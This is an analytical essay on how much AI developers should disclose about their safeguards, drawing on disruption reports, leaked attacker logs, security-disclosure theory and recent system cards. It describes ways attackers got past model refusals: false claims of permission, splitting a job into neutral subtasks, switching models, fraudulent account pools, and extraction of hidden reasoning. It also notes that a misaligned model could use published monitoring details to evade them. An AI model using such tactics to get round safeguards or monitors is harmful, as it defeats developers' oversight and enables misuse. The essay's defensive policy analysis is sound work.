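Several actors returned soon after Anthropic banned them. In May 2026, the company closed the accounts of a service that gave researchers in unsupported countries covert access to Claude, including virologists whose work could make a virus more dangerous. The operator was back within days. He then changed the service so that it sent more permissive models the requests that Claude would refuse.

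Companies that copy Claude's abilities by training their own models on its answers have been just as persistent. Anthropic calls this illicit distillation when it is covert and on an industrial scale. After Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it attributed to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool.

Another Chinese company, Zhipu, tried to extract the cyber skills of Anthropic's Fable model, which has stronger safeguards. It eventually gave up and switched to an older Claude model and another American developer's leading model. Anthropic says that Zhipu's employees chose these models specifically because they judged their safeguards to be weaker. This is unusually direct evidence of deflection, since researchers normally have to infer an attacker's reasons from its choice of next target.

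Anthropic had not yet published these actors' cases, so they were responding to bans and safeguards rather than to publicity. The evidence on the effects of publicity is weaker. Anthropic first disclosed distillation campaigns in February 2026, and has since disrupted more campaigns, by seven Chinese companies. The disclosure didn't end the practice, but there might have been even more campaigns without it.

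The October edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) also describes a repeat offender, an influence operation that probably came from Russia. The operation used ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed intended for other companies' video models. A developer might mistake this kind of move for a success, because misuse of its own model falls while the operation continues elsewhere.

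### What attackers' own logs show

Developers see only what happens on their own systems, but attackers sometimes leave records elsewhere. Programs such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini log prompts on the user's computer. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) explains that some hackers accidentally exposed these logs online. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* (August 2026) analyzes a large collection of them.

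When the model refused a request, many of the hackers claimed that they had permission or owned the system, and the model often accepted this without proof. Cisco Talos found no sophisticated attempts to disguise requests and concluded that the safeguards gave little protection.

Some refusals did hold. Models often asked for proof of permission from inexperienced users who wanted to attack a company's systems. One model wrote a basic tool for denial-of-service attacks, then repeatedly resisted the man building it, who seemed to control nearly 2,000 internet-connected televisions. Another hacker met a refusal and switched to a model without safeguards, which complied.

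These hackers seem to have learned by trial and error what the safeguards would allow. In the earlier example of protected targets, an attacker would not test a target if the test wasn't worthwhile for him. A request to an AI model takes almost no effort or money, and a refusal usually has no further consequences. Bans make testing harder, but not much harder if the attacker can easily get another account. A disruption report that mentions common ways around safeguards in general terms would therefore have taught these hackers little.

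Precise details about what a developer's detectors look for may be more useful to more skilled attackers, who could use them in planning. The makers of one attack platform, Hephaestus, planned carefully. They gave each AI agent only a small part of the job and described it in neutral language, and Cisco Talos found little or no sign that any model had objected.

The logs can't show how often safeguards fail. They come only from people careless enough to expose them, so they probably overrepresent unskilled attackers, and they are likely to miss people who gave up after their first refusal or never tried. Cisco Talos also often could not tell criminals from legitimate security testers, so the model may have been right to help in some cases.

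### What a comparison group would show

None of these cases shows what the actor would have done if the defender had stopped the operation without publishing anything. A developer could study the effect of publication by disrupting operations as usual, warning the victims and other defenders privately, and then choosing at random which cases to publish at once and which to publish six months later.

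Suppose 60 percent of the actors in unpublished cases return within six months, compared with 40 percent of those in published cases. A difference this large would arise by chance about one time in eight with 30 actors in each group, but only about one time in 200 with 100 in each group. Anthropic bans enough accounts that a trial of this size seems possible, but many accounts may belong to the same actor, so several developers might have to combine their cases.

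The developers would have to combine their data on returning actors anyway, because an actor who moves to another company's model has not stopped. Even then, they would count only the returns they detect. An actor who learns from a report how to hide better will look like one who has given up. Evidence from outside the developers' systems, such as victims' records and recovered prompt logs, could help distinguish actors who are hiding from those who have stopped.

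A trial of this kind would measure the effect on the actors in the reports, but not on everyone else who reads them. To study whether the reports deter other attackers or give them methods to copy, the developers could randomly choose which methods to describe in detail and which to mention only in general terms, then track how often other attackers use each one. They would have to exclude any method too dangerous to publish, so this second trial could not measure the harm from revealing the most dangerous ones.

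## Open design and secret details

People other than attackers also read what a defender publishes about her defenses. Outsiders may find a flaw and report it, other defenders may copy what works, and the public may use the information to decide whether to trust her. The models in the earlier sections leave these readers out.

In June 2004, the US Department of Homeland Security urged regulators to keep network outage reports secret, fearing that the reports would give terrorists a "virtual road map" to targets. Schneier (2004), in *The Non-Security of Secrecy*, argued that secrecy usually adds only a false sense of security, and that customers need this information to compare companies.

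A defender may also have selfish reasons for secrecy. In *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, Swire (2001) argues that government agencies and companies with monopoly power tend to hide more than is best for society.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883, the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers. The second was that a cipher system must not need to be kept secret, so that it does no harm if the enemy gets hold of it. The modern version, known as Kerckhoffs's principle, is that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key, the short secret that lets authorized users read the messages.

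If the key is a string of 128 bits, an attacker who knows the whole design still has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ keys to try. If the design offers no shortcut, trying them all at a trillion keys per second would take about 10¹⁹ years.

The key is a better secret than the design because it is easier to replace. Users can switch to a new key the same day an enemy steals the old one, but if the enemy learns a secret design, they have to invent another and replace every machine that uses the old one.

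Police who publish their patrol probabilities but hide today's roster follow the same principle, because they can replace the roster every day. The honeypots in the Rouxii study did not meet Kerckhoffs's standard, since AI attackers that knew the telltale signs recognized nearly all of them.

Kerckhoffs advised defenders to design systems that would survive exposure. In a comment that *Kerckhoffs' Principle* quotes, the computer scientist Steven Bellovin points out that Kerckhoffs said neither "publish everything" nor "keep everything secret". A defender can follow the advice and still keep her design secret, as governments often do with ciphers for classified information. If her system would not survive exposure, publishing it helps her only if somebody then helps her fix it.

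### When disclosure helps security

Programmers often say there is "no security through obscurity", while a Second World War slogan warned that "loose lips sink ships". Law professor Peter Swire set out to explain when each is right in his 2004 article *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*. According to Cybersecurity Wiki's summary of the article, the answer depends on how much disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders.

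Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) notes that Swire's model ranks these effects only as high or low. The race from the first section can give them illustrative numbers. In that race, the attacker's chance of finding a flaw first is his share of the total search speed. Suppose both sides search equally fast without disclosure, and disclosure makes any side it helps four times as fast.

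| Swire's name for the case | Whom disclosure helps | Attacker's chance of finding the flaw first |
|---|---|---|
| Open source | Defenders | 20 percent |
| Military | Attackers | 80 percent |
| Information sharing | Both | 50 percent |
| Public domain | Neither | 50 percent |

When disclosure would help both sides, the defender does best to tell only other defenders, which reduces the attacker's chance of success to 20 percent. An army can do this because it knows who its members are and can order them to improve their defenses. A software company often can't because, as Swire points out, thousands or even millions of people may have to install a fix, and it is hard to tell them all about a flaw without attackers hearing of it too.

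### First attacks and repeated attacks

Swire's main example of a hidden defense is a pit covered with leaves. It works well against the first trespasser, but anyone who survives it, or sees someone fall in, will walk around it next time. Hiding a defense therefore works less well when attackers can try repeatedly, learn from each attempt and share what they learn.

In another of his examples, a program has 12 possible ways in, and the designer has set traps on 11 of them that permanently freeze the program. A hacker with one copy has a one in 12 chance of choosing the safe way in, but a hacker with 12 copies is certain to find it, after an average of 6.5 attempts, and can then post it online. An army besieging a city suffers heavy losses in each attempt, whereas hackers can probe a network thousands of times from home. Swire reports that attackers were targeting the US military's computers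 more than 10,000 times a month.

The security researcher Dave Aitel (2004) objected on a mailing list that a hacker needs only one copy of a program, because he can run it as often as he likes. Swire replied that a hacker can't do this when the program runs on someone else's computer and he lacks continuous access to it.

A defender can also make repeated attacks more like first attacks by changing the defense. If the safe way into the program moved at random after each attempt, 12 attempts would have only a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once, and the next hacker would learn nothing from a success. But changes can introduce new faults and inconvenience honest users, such as when they have to choose a new password every 90 days.

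Surveillance is an exception, because a trespasser can pass a hidden camera many times without learning it is there. Swire therefore thinks the security argument for openness applies to firewalls and mass-market software, but not to wiretaps or systems that detect intruders. He adds that there may be other reasons to be open about surveillance, such as checking that the people who run it obey the law.

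A defender can sometimes reveal what surveillance has found without revealing how. In the First World War, British intelligence decoded a telegram in which Germany offered Mexico an alliance against the United States. It arranged for the telegram to become public but made it look like a leak from the Mexican government, so that Germany would not realize Britain could read its codes.

For other defenses, it may be unclear how much an attacker learns from an attack. In a reply on Shostack's blog, Swire agreed that this is often hard to estimate. A defender who uses Swire's model may therefore not know which row of the table applies.

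### Open and closed systems

Source code, the human-readable text of a program, helps both attackers and defenders find flaws. If it speeds up both sides by the same factor, the attacker's chance of winning the race to find a flaw stays the same. Ross Anderson, in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent*, derives a similar result from the theory of software testing.

In this theory, a large program's failure rate is roughly K/t, where t is the time spent testing it and K depends on the initial quality of the code. Testers find the most obvious flaws first, so each further improvement takes longer.

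Suppose K is 1 and testers have spent 10,000 hours on a program with public source code. An attacker then needs about 10,000 hours to find a flaw they missed. Now suppose that neither testers nor attackers can see the code, which makes every flaw five times as hard to find. In 10,000 hours, the testers find only as many flaws as they would in 2,000 hours with the code, so more flaws remain. An attacker with the code would need about 2,000 hours to find one of them, but without it he needs five times as long, which is again about 10,000 hours.

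Anderson argues that testing by outsiders soon outweighs the advantage a company gets from showing the code only to its own testers. If 50 employees test for 500 hours each and the code makes them 100 times as effective, their work equals 2.5 million hours of testing without the code. But 50,000 customers who try out the program for 500 hours each add 25 million hours. The company would keep more of its advantage if the program had few users or if its own experts did most of the testing.

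Anderson's result assumes that a system has many independent flaws, and that people find them at random and fix them immediately. He doesn't claim that real systems meet these conditions. He compares his theorem to one in economics, which shows that different types of auction raise the same revenue under ideal conditions. The auction theorem is useful mainly because it directs attention to the conditions that matter in practice.

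Public source code can help attackers more than defenders before repairs are installed, particularly when somebody publishes a new type of attack and hackers can quickly check which programs it works on. Repairs can also be slow to arrive. Anderson cites a study which found that IBM fixed bugs in its mainframe software the eighth time somebody reported them. Customers may then put off installing a repair because it might crash an important system.

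Flaws may also be related, so finding one can lead to others. Banks had used special processors to protect the PINs of cash cards for about 20 years, and few people outside the industry had taken an interest in them. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and Anderson judges that the technology became largely ineffective. Obscurity had protected the processors for years, but it had also kept away outsiders who might have found the flaws when they were cheaper to fix.

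Attackers have the advantage when a system has a very large number of flaws that are each hard to find. In Anderson's example, a system has a million flaws, each of which takes an average of a billion hours to find. An attacker needs only one, which takes him about 1,000 hours to find. A defender who searches for a million hours finds about 1,000 of the million flaws, so the chance that she has already removed the one he found is about one in 1,000.

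Openness may also improve the code, because programmers may take more care when they know that others will read it. Anderson notes that Windows and the open-source GNU/Linux each had about 50 reported vulnerabilities a year, although Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users to test it. By the formula, Windows should have been 10 to 20 times as reliable. He infers that Linux made up the difference through better code or more effective testing. The comparison is rough, because the number of reported flaws also depends on how hard people look and whether they report what they find.

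### Publishing software flaws

People who find a software flaw face a similar choice. If they publish it, the vendor has more reason to fix it, but attackers can use it against anyone who hasn't installed the fix.

Much of the evidence that publication speeds up repairs comes from the experience of people who find flaws. According to Schneier, vendors used to deny that flaws existed until somebody published them. Anderson's team found that vendors often kept quiet about flaws and repaired them only when forced to, for example by television coverage. Bellovin and Bush (2002), in *Security Through Obscurity Dangerous*, mention a weakness in the internet's domain name system that attackers knew about long before most defenders did. They think this probably delayed the development of better protection.

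But publication doesn't always speed up repairs. Anderson's team once gave a vendor time to repair a flaw before publication, and the vendor spent all of it arguing about which department was to blame. Other vendors told customers that published attacks were "not important", so the customers did nothing. Such cases can't show how much publication speeds up repairs on average, because quick, undisputed repairs are less likely to become anecdotes.

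Rescorla (2004), in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea*, wrote that there was little data on how attacks develop after a flaw is published, with one major exception, a study by Browne and colleagues. They found that the total number of attacks using a flaw grows roughly with the square root of the time since disclosure. If there are 100 attacks in the first 25 days, for example, there will be about 200 by day 100 and 400 by day 400. A customer who waits a month to install a repair therefore misses much of the benefit, because about half of the attacks in the first 100 days come in the first 25. But a count that starts at disclosure can't show how many attacks would have happened if nobody had published the flaw.

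Whether publishing a flaw is worthwhile depends largely on how likely attackers are to find it anyway. Suppose a million computers have the flaw, and 20 percent of them still lack the repair when attacks begin after publication. If attackers break into every computer they can, publication leads to 200,000 break-ins. Without publication or repairs, the expected number is 10,000 if attackers have a 1 percent chance of finding the flaw, and 500,000 if they have a 50 percent chance. In this example, publication reduces expected break-ins only if that chance is above 20 percent.

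Rescorla studied databases of known flaws and concluded that finding and repairing flaws reduces the number remaining very slowly. If many flaws remain, attackers are unlikely to find the same one as a well-meaning researcher. As Anderson summarizes the argument, a repair then makes the program hardly any safer but makes computers without the repair trivially easy to attack. Rescorla therefore argued at a 2004 workshop for delaying disclosure. At the same workshop, Arora, Telang and Xu argued for faster disclosure or greater liability for vendors. The case for delay is weaker if researchers and attackers look in the same places, such as recently added code, because they are then more likely to find the same flaws.

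The usual compromise is to warn the vendor privately and publish after a fixed period. Security experts told Swire that knowledge of a new attack often spreads surprisingly slowly among hackers, which leaves time to prepare a fix. Many hackers follow a ready-made script and give up if one step fails. The React2Shell case suggests that a hacker with an AI system may be able to keep going.

### AI research and weaknesses without a quick fix

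In February 2019, OpenAI held back the largest version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared that people would use the model to mass-produce fake reviews and news. It called its gradual release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Two master's students at Brown University reproduced the model and argued that partial publication was futile. One of them contrasted OpenAI's delay of several months with the month or so that is common before software flaws are disclosed.

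Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, question whether lessons from software apply to AI research. They argue that publishing a software flaw often helps defenders because programmers can usually fix it within weeks and send the fix to everyone, whereas other weaknesses are harder to remove.

| Published knowledge | Possible fix | How the fix reaches people |
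|---|---|---|
| A flaw in a program | A repair that removes it completely | Often automatically, over the internet |
| How to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key | Locks without a master key | Somebody replaces the locks by hand |
| How to imitate a person's voice with AI | No simple one | People stop trusting familiar voices |

A computer security researcher published the master-key attack in 2003. Publication was normal in his field, but locksmiths accused him of being irresponsible. In the voice example, criminals used artificial speech to impersonate a company's chief executive on the telephone. Shevlane and Dafoe think AI is especially likely to exploit social habits of this kind, because it automates things that previously only people could do. These habits are useful, so people lose something by giving them up.

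Software that detects AI-generated material may help, but attackers can adapt to it. The researchers who built Grover, a model that writes fake news, also built a detector for its articles. When the researchers removed the articles it caught, the rest were harder to detect until they retrained the detector on many new examples. Detection can also be impractical. A telephone company might have to monitor ordinary calls to catch a fake voice, and it would sometimes raise false alarms.

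The harm from publishing research depends on who reads it. Shevlane and Dafoe expect publication to be most helpful to attackers who can apply the knowledge but could not have discovered it themselves. A government that spreads disinformation may have researchers who don't need the paper, but many smaller groups have no such researchers. Code is most useful to less skilled attackers, and a trained model is most useful to those who can't afford to train one. Defenders may gain little from publication if they are large technology companies with many AI researchers of their own.

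Researchers sometimes argue that publishing a result does no harm because someone else will soon publish it anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this argument because everyone in a field could use it to justify publishing. They think researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research harms security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They call their analysis preliminary, and it leaves out other benefits of open research, such as scientific progress and public oversight of laboratories.

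Their argument is strongest for misuse that exploits people's habits, but some weaknesses in AI systems are more like software flaws. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can change a filter for every user at once, although it can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) proposes numbered public records of safety hazards that developers have fixed in AI systems, similar to the software industry's identifiers for security flaws. Other developers could then check their own systems for the same problems.

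Shevlane and Dafoe also warn that attackers can sometimes use defensive knowledge, for example by studying a detector's design to learn how to avoid it.

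## Which safeguard details AI developers should publish

Both customers and attackers read an AI developer's description of its safeguards. How much the description helps attackers depends on what they could have learned just by using the system.

### Cheap attempts and informative refusals

The attacker in the running example leaves a protected target alone because each attempt costs him 30. Somebody who wants to misuse an AI system may only have to type another message. If an attempt costs him 1, he expects to gain 0.2 × 100 − 1 = 19 from attacking a protected target, so telling him about the protection no longer deters him.

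Attackers can also keep trying, and safeguards can fail when attackers adapt to them. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, note that in developers' tests up to July 2025, prompt injection succeeded about half the time when the attacker had ten tries. The Decoder reports that about 3.8 percent of the stronger prompt injections succeeded against a later model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. At that rate, if attempts were independent, an attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 18 tries.

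A developer can close an attacker's account, but the attacker can often open another. In July 2026, somebody tried to extract hidden reasoning from OpenAI's models with 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users in two days, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. Suppose the developer detects half of all attempts and a new account costs 5. The attacker's expected penalty is then 2.5 per attempt, far below the 19 he expects to gain. To be deterred, he would have to lose more than 38 each time he is detected. A loss that large is more likely if he risks prosecution, or if the developer checks users' identities so that he can't easily return.

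A safeguard's strength alone can still deter him if few enough attempts succeed. If only 0.2 percent do, each attempt wins him 0.2 on average, less than the 1 it costs. But he doesn't need the developer to tell him this, because he will notice that he keeps failing.

Attackers learn from each refusal, so keeping a detail secret helps the developer only if attackers can't easily discover it by trying. Publishing the detail is worthwhile if the benefit of deterring attackers or helping outside reviewers outweighs the help it gives to attackers who would not otherwise have found it.

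### That a safeguard exists and what it blocks

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes two versions of the same model. Claude Mythos 5 is for a few vetted partners, and Claude Fable 5 is for everyone, with extra safeguards. The card lists the topics that trigger these safeguards: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation attempts, and work that would speed up frontier AI development.

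If a classifier flags a request in Anthropic's own apps, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the app tells the user. Programmers who use the model through the API normally get a refusal that names the category.

Publishing this much tells attackers almost nothing they couldn't learn from one blocked request. Honest users gain more, because a security researcher who knows why Fable refused can try another tool or apply for one of Anthropic's programs for vetted users. Reviewers can also ask whether the categories are too broad or leave something out.

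Readers could learn from a complete list of forbidden techniques which ones experts consider most dangerous, and then look for those elsewhere. The developer can instead illustrate the boundary with harmless examples. For instance, when Anthropic trained an earlier set of classifiers, it treated questions about mustard as acceptable but not questions about mustard gas, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Anthropic has a new way to protect large language models against jailbreaks* (2025).

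### A safeguard that users could not see

When Anthropic released Fable on June 9, 2026, the safeguard for frontier AI development worked differently from the others. According to the system card's original wording, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) preserved, if Fable detected a request to help build, for example, the infrastructure for training large models, it would still answer, but Anthropic would make the answer less effective without notifying the user. It could do this by changing the prompt, steering the model's internal activity or adjusting some of its parameters.

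Anthropic had published its policy but hidden when it was applying it. When it applied the policy, Fable users received deliberately weakened answers that looked like the model's best effort. A police force that announces random patrols but keeps the roster secret also withholds information, but it doesn't give drivers anything false.

Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, according to Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. That is a small share of all requests, but the people who work near the boundary would meet it much more often. Suppose 5 percent of Fable's ordinary answers are poor, and the safeguard weakens 20 percent of an engineer's requests. When she gets a poor answer, the chance that the safeguard caused it is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05), or 83 percent. For a user with the average rate of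 0.03 percent, the chance is below 1 percent. (Only the 0.03 percent is Anthropic's figure.)

Researchers and developers objected within hours. Goldman quotes Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, calling the policy "anti-science". Goldman also quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, who thought it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. By the next day, Anthropic had apologized and said it would make the safeguard visible. Flagged requests now go to Opus 4.8, with a notice.

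Willison also reproduces Anthropic's explanation that a visible safeguard has to be robust because users can probe it, and making it robust takes time. Anthropic said an invisible safeguard could have a narrower target, which let the company release the model quickly with very few false positives, but it concluded that this "was the wrong tradeoff".

The explanation is reasonable but incomplete. A notice gives an attacker an instant, reliable result for every attempt, whereas without one he has to judge the quality of each answer. But the safeguard was aimed at people who build AI systems, and even without a notice they can often run the code they receive and measure how well it works. Anthropic also warned that making the safeguard visible might mean more false positives for users while it refined the classifiers.

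The critics knew about the hidden safeguard because Anthropic disclosed it in one paragraph of its 319-page system card. If Anthropic had left that paragraph out, it might have avoided the criticism, at least for a while. Other developers could conclude that it is safer to say nothing, which is a reason to require this kind of disclosure instead of relying on goodwill.

OpenAI has also said that it may block suspicious requests or route them to less capable models, according to Swiss IT Magazine's *OpenAI verschärft Sicherheitskonzept für eigene KI-Modelle*. Users can learn from a general statement like this that their requests may be rerouted, but they need a notice at the time to know whether it has happened to them.

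### Test results

Developers increasingly publish figures on how well their safeguards work. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reported tests of whether attackers could recover its models' protected reasoning, the intermediate steps a model writes before it answers. Competitors want this text to train their own models. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* gives the results for a second kind of attack, shown in the lower row of the table.

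| What the attackers tried to recover | Success against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards | Success against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from an earlier request | 54.0 percent | 0.2 percent |
| Reasoning from the current request | 22.9 percent | 0.9 percent |

Whether a success rate of 0.2 percent is low enough depends on what the attacker wants. A campaign of 16,000 attempts, like the one in July, would succeed about 8,640 times on average at the old rate of 54 percent and 32 times at the new rate. Thirty-two pieces of reasoning would be little use for training a model, so the new safeguards would probably defeat that campaign. But if a single success gave someone instructions for a weapon, 32 would be far too many.

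The tests covered only attempts to extract reasoning, so they don't show how well OpenAI's safeguards prevent other misuse. OpenAI ran them itself, using automated attackers that adapted to the defenses, and it changed the model as well as the safeguards. The results also combine six attacker models, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展*, a Chinese news report, so one model could have succeeded much more often than the combined rate suggests. If the six made equally many attempts and five never succeeded, the sixth would have a success rate of 1.2 percent.

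OpenAI published the 54 percent figure when it announced that it had strengthened its defenses. Publishing it earlier would have invited attacks. This suggests that developers should give bad results to reviewers at once and to the public after fixing the flaw. The rule needs a deadline for publication, or a developer could keep a bad result secret forever by never fixing the flaw.

Anthropic used a different measure in October 2026. It said the amount of reasoning text that distillers extracted from Claude had fallen to between a tenth and a hundredth of its earlier level (The Straits Times, *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*). This figure covers real attacks, not simulated ones, but Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects. If some distillers had learned to avoid detection, the measured fall would be larger than the real one. Readers can't use the two companies'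 figures to decide which has the better safeguards.

Comparable figures would help customers and regulators, but attackers would read them too. Zhipu's employees, mentioned in the section on disruption reports, moved to models whose safeguards they judged to be weaker. A public ranking would help others find such models. Even without a ranking, attackers might treat a developer that publishes no results as an easy target, as in the unraveling argument. That would give developers with weak safeguards a reason to improve them, but until they did, some misuse would move to their models.

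Developers should publish the conditions of a safeguard test along with the result. Anthropic reports that Fable's cyber safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs on ExploitBench, a set of tasks that involve attacking known flaws in the engine of the Chrome browser. But the tasks were openly about building exploits, and a real attacker may disguise his aim. The safeguards also took an average of 27 turns to flag a run, and some of the work may already be finished by then. A reader who saw only the 99 percent detection rate would miss both points. Attackers would probably learn little from these details, because disguising a request is the first thing many of them try.

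### Prizes for breaking a safeguard

A developer can also invite the public to test its claims. Before it announced a new set of classifiers in February 2025, Anthropic gave experienced jailbreakers ten forbidden questions and offered $15,000 to anyone who could get Claude to answer all of them with one method. According to company figures reported by SecurityInfoWatch, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying, and none got answers to more than five. In a separate test with 10,000 automatically generated prompts, 86 percent succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4 percent with them.

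The challenge is better evidence than a developer's assurance because the participants wanted to prove Anthropic wrong. But the $15,000 prize, which nobody won, would have paid only $5 an hour for the 3,000 hours they spent. A government or a criminal group might put in much more effort. Anthropic then opened a public demonstration with eight levels, and reported that four people had passed all of them within about a week.

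A challenge also gives people who find a bypass a reason to report it. Someone who could sell the bypass for $5,000 would earn more by claiming the prize. The developer then learns about the flaw first and can repair it before describing it in public. A prize works poorly against attackers who want to use the bypass themselves and value it at more than the prize.

### The design of a safeguard

Anthropic publishes the outline of Fable's cyber safeguard. A probe screens all traffic by reading the model's internal activity, and passes anything suspicious to a separate language model. The verdicts of the probe and the second model together determine whether the system blocks the conversation. Anthropic trained the system on forbidden exchanges, on variations that imitate the jailbreaks it worries about most, and on attacks from automated testers.

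A two-stage design, in which a second model reviews the requests that a probe flags, lets a developer check every request with little compute and still make few mistakes. As a simplified example, suppose the probe wrongly flags 1 percent of honest requests and the second model wrongly confirms 5 percent of those. The system then blocks only 0.05 percent of honest requests. If the probe catches 98 percent of harmful requests and the second model confirms 95 percent of those, the system stops about 93 percent of harmful requests.

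A reviewer who knows this design can ask for each stage's error rates, and will see that a harmful request gets through if either stage misses it. An attacker can see this too, but still doesn't know which requests either stage would miss. The outline therefore seems to help reviewers more than attackers.

Some safeguards work just as well when attackers understand them. OpenAI now ties protected reasoning to the conversation that produced it. If a user changes an earlier message, the system discards the reasoning that followed, IT之家 reports. Knowing this rule doesn't help anyone break it, so it meets Kerckhoffs's standard. Classifiers generally don't meet it, because they learn from examples and have blind spots that even their developers haven't found. A copy of the classifier or its training data would help an attacker find those blind spots.

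OpenAI has nevertheless released classifiers that anyone can download. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two models that judge messages against a written policy that each website or company supplies. A site could treat its policy somewhat like the key in Kerckhoffs's principle, keeping the text private and rewriting it the same day if it leaks.

But an attacker who can roughly guess the policy's contents can test his messages privately on his own copy of the classifier, whereas every failed attempt on a developer's servers would leave a record. Open classifiers are therefore best suited to sites that could not build their own, such as a gaming forum that wants to find posts about cheating. For the most dangerous kinds of misuse, a developer has good reason to publish the classifier's design but keep the classifier itself private.

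### Thresholds and monitoring rules

Classifiers often give each request a score and block those above a threshold. Suppose the scores run from 0 to 100, and an attacker can write a request with any score he likes. He can find the threshold in seven attempts by halving the remaining range each time. If attempts carry no penalty, there is little point in keeping the threshold secret. But if each attempt carries a 10 percent chance of a ban, he has a 52 percent chance of losing his account before he finishes.

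A real attacker doesn't see the scores, so his search is harder. For the same reason, a published threshold would mean little to him unless he also had the classifier. It would also mean little to most reviewers, who want to know how many harmful requests get through and how many legitimate ones the system blocks. A developer can publish these error rates without the threshold. Anthropic did this for its safeguards against distillation, which it said had a false positive rate below 0.1 percent.

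Rules for monitoring accounts are more valuable to attackers, because a banned user usually can't tell which of his actions got him banned. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and some customers split their money into smaller deposits to avoid a report. AI users could similarly split their requests among more accounts. Tom's Hardware reports that Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, relayed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Anthropic in ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, or about 56 requests per account. Suppose Anthropic had investigated every account that sent more than 50. If Moonshot had known this, it could have stayed within the limit by adding about 620 accounts.

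Developers mostly publish the scale of their enforcement and keep secret the rules that trigger it. OpenAI said in November that it took action each week against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts involved in distillation, and Anthropic reported banning tens of thousands. Such figures may deter people who can't easily replace an account. They also show how easily other people can replace theirs, so they are weak evidence that enforcement works.

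Honest users have a stronger claim to know that monitoring takes place. They may want to keep confidential work off a system whose developer reads flagged conversations, and they need a way to appeal if the developer bans them by mistake. A developer can disclose that it monitors and offer appeals without revealing which patterns it looks for.

Safeguard details could be useful to AI models as well as to human attackers. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) considers models that developers use for their own research, where one danger is that the model itself works against its developer. The paper warns that details of the safeguards could help a misaligned model evade them. Such a model might read published details online or learn them in training, which is another reason to keep precise monitoring rules private.

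### Known bypasses

A working bypass is the most useful detail a developer could give an attacker, and publishing it before it is fixed does not deter attacks. Developers have to decide when to disclose it and to whom.

In early July 2026, independent researchers tested ways to recover hidden reasoning from models made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They reported the flaws privately, and after the companies acknowledged the report, the researchers found that the same attacks no longer worked. Their paper is dated August 10, little more than a month after the tests, so in this case private reporting didn't delay publication for long.

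The campaign against OpenAI began on July 1 and peaked on July 24 and 25, before the paper appeared. OpenAI describes the flaws the researchers found as related to the campaign. This suggests attackers and well-meaning researchers were looking in the same places at about the same time. It is only one case, but it counts against the hope that attackers will overlook undisclosed flaws.

The companies could close this route for every user by changing their own servers. But when a developer trains a model to refuse one jailbreak, a slight variation of it may still work, and publishing the original would then give attackers a starting point. Developers should therefore check whether variations still work before they describe a bypass in detail.

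Other developers may have the same flaw and need to hear about it before the public does. OpenAI gave its findings to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and to governments. This is the information-sharing case in Swire's model. Such warnings may not reach companies outside the group or people who run downloaded models.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks and apply safeguards. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments. They may remove passages to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but as far as those concerns allow, they must describe what kind of information they removed and why. They must also keep the full text for five years.

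SB 53 also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. A developer that bluffed about a safeguard against biological weapons could therefore break the law, even if it only meant to deter attackers.

Developers who sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice send their safety frameworks and model reports to the EU's AI Office. They publish only summaries, and only where these are necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can leave out anything that would make their safeguards less effective or reveal sensitive commercial information.

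New York's RAISE Act also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and lets them redact it. None of the three sets of rules requires a developer to publish classifier thresholds or bypasses it has not fixed.

The rules are vaguer about models that developers use internally. SB 53 requires quarterly summaries of the risk assessments for such use, but these go to the state. The Code calls for a description of how the developer has used the model. Charnock and colleagues point out that neither specifies what information about internal use developers should disclose or make public.

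Developers therefore make the first decision about which details are too dangerous to publish. SB 53 limits this power somewhat by requiring them to explain redactions, so readers at least learn that something is missing. Readers still can't tell whether the missing passage would help attackers or only embarrass the company.

### Who should see the withheld details

One answer is that developers should withhold much less. Sidhpurwala and colleagues proposed public records of the safety hazards that developers have fixed. They argue that organizations such as banks and hospitals need to know an AI system's limitations before they rely on it, so that they can add their own checks or have a person review its output where it is weak. Current system cards make these limitations hard to assess because each developer uses its own format. The proposed records would be standardized, so organizations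 could compare systems and automate part of the work.

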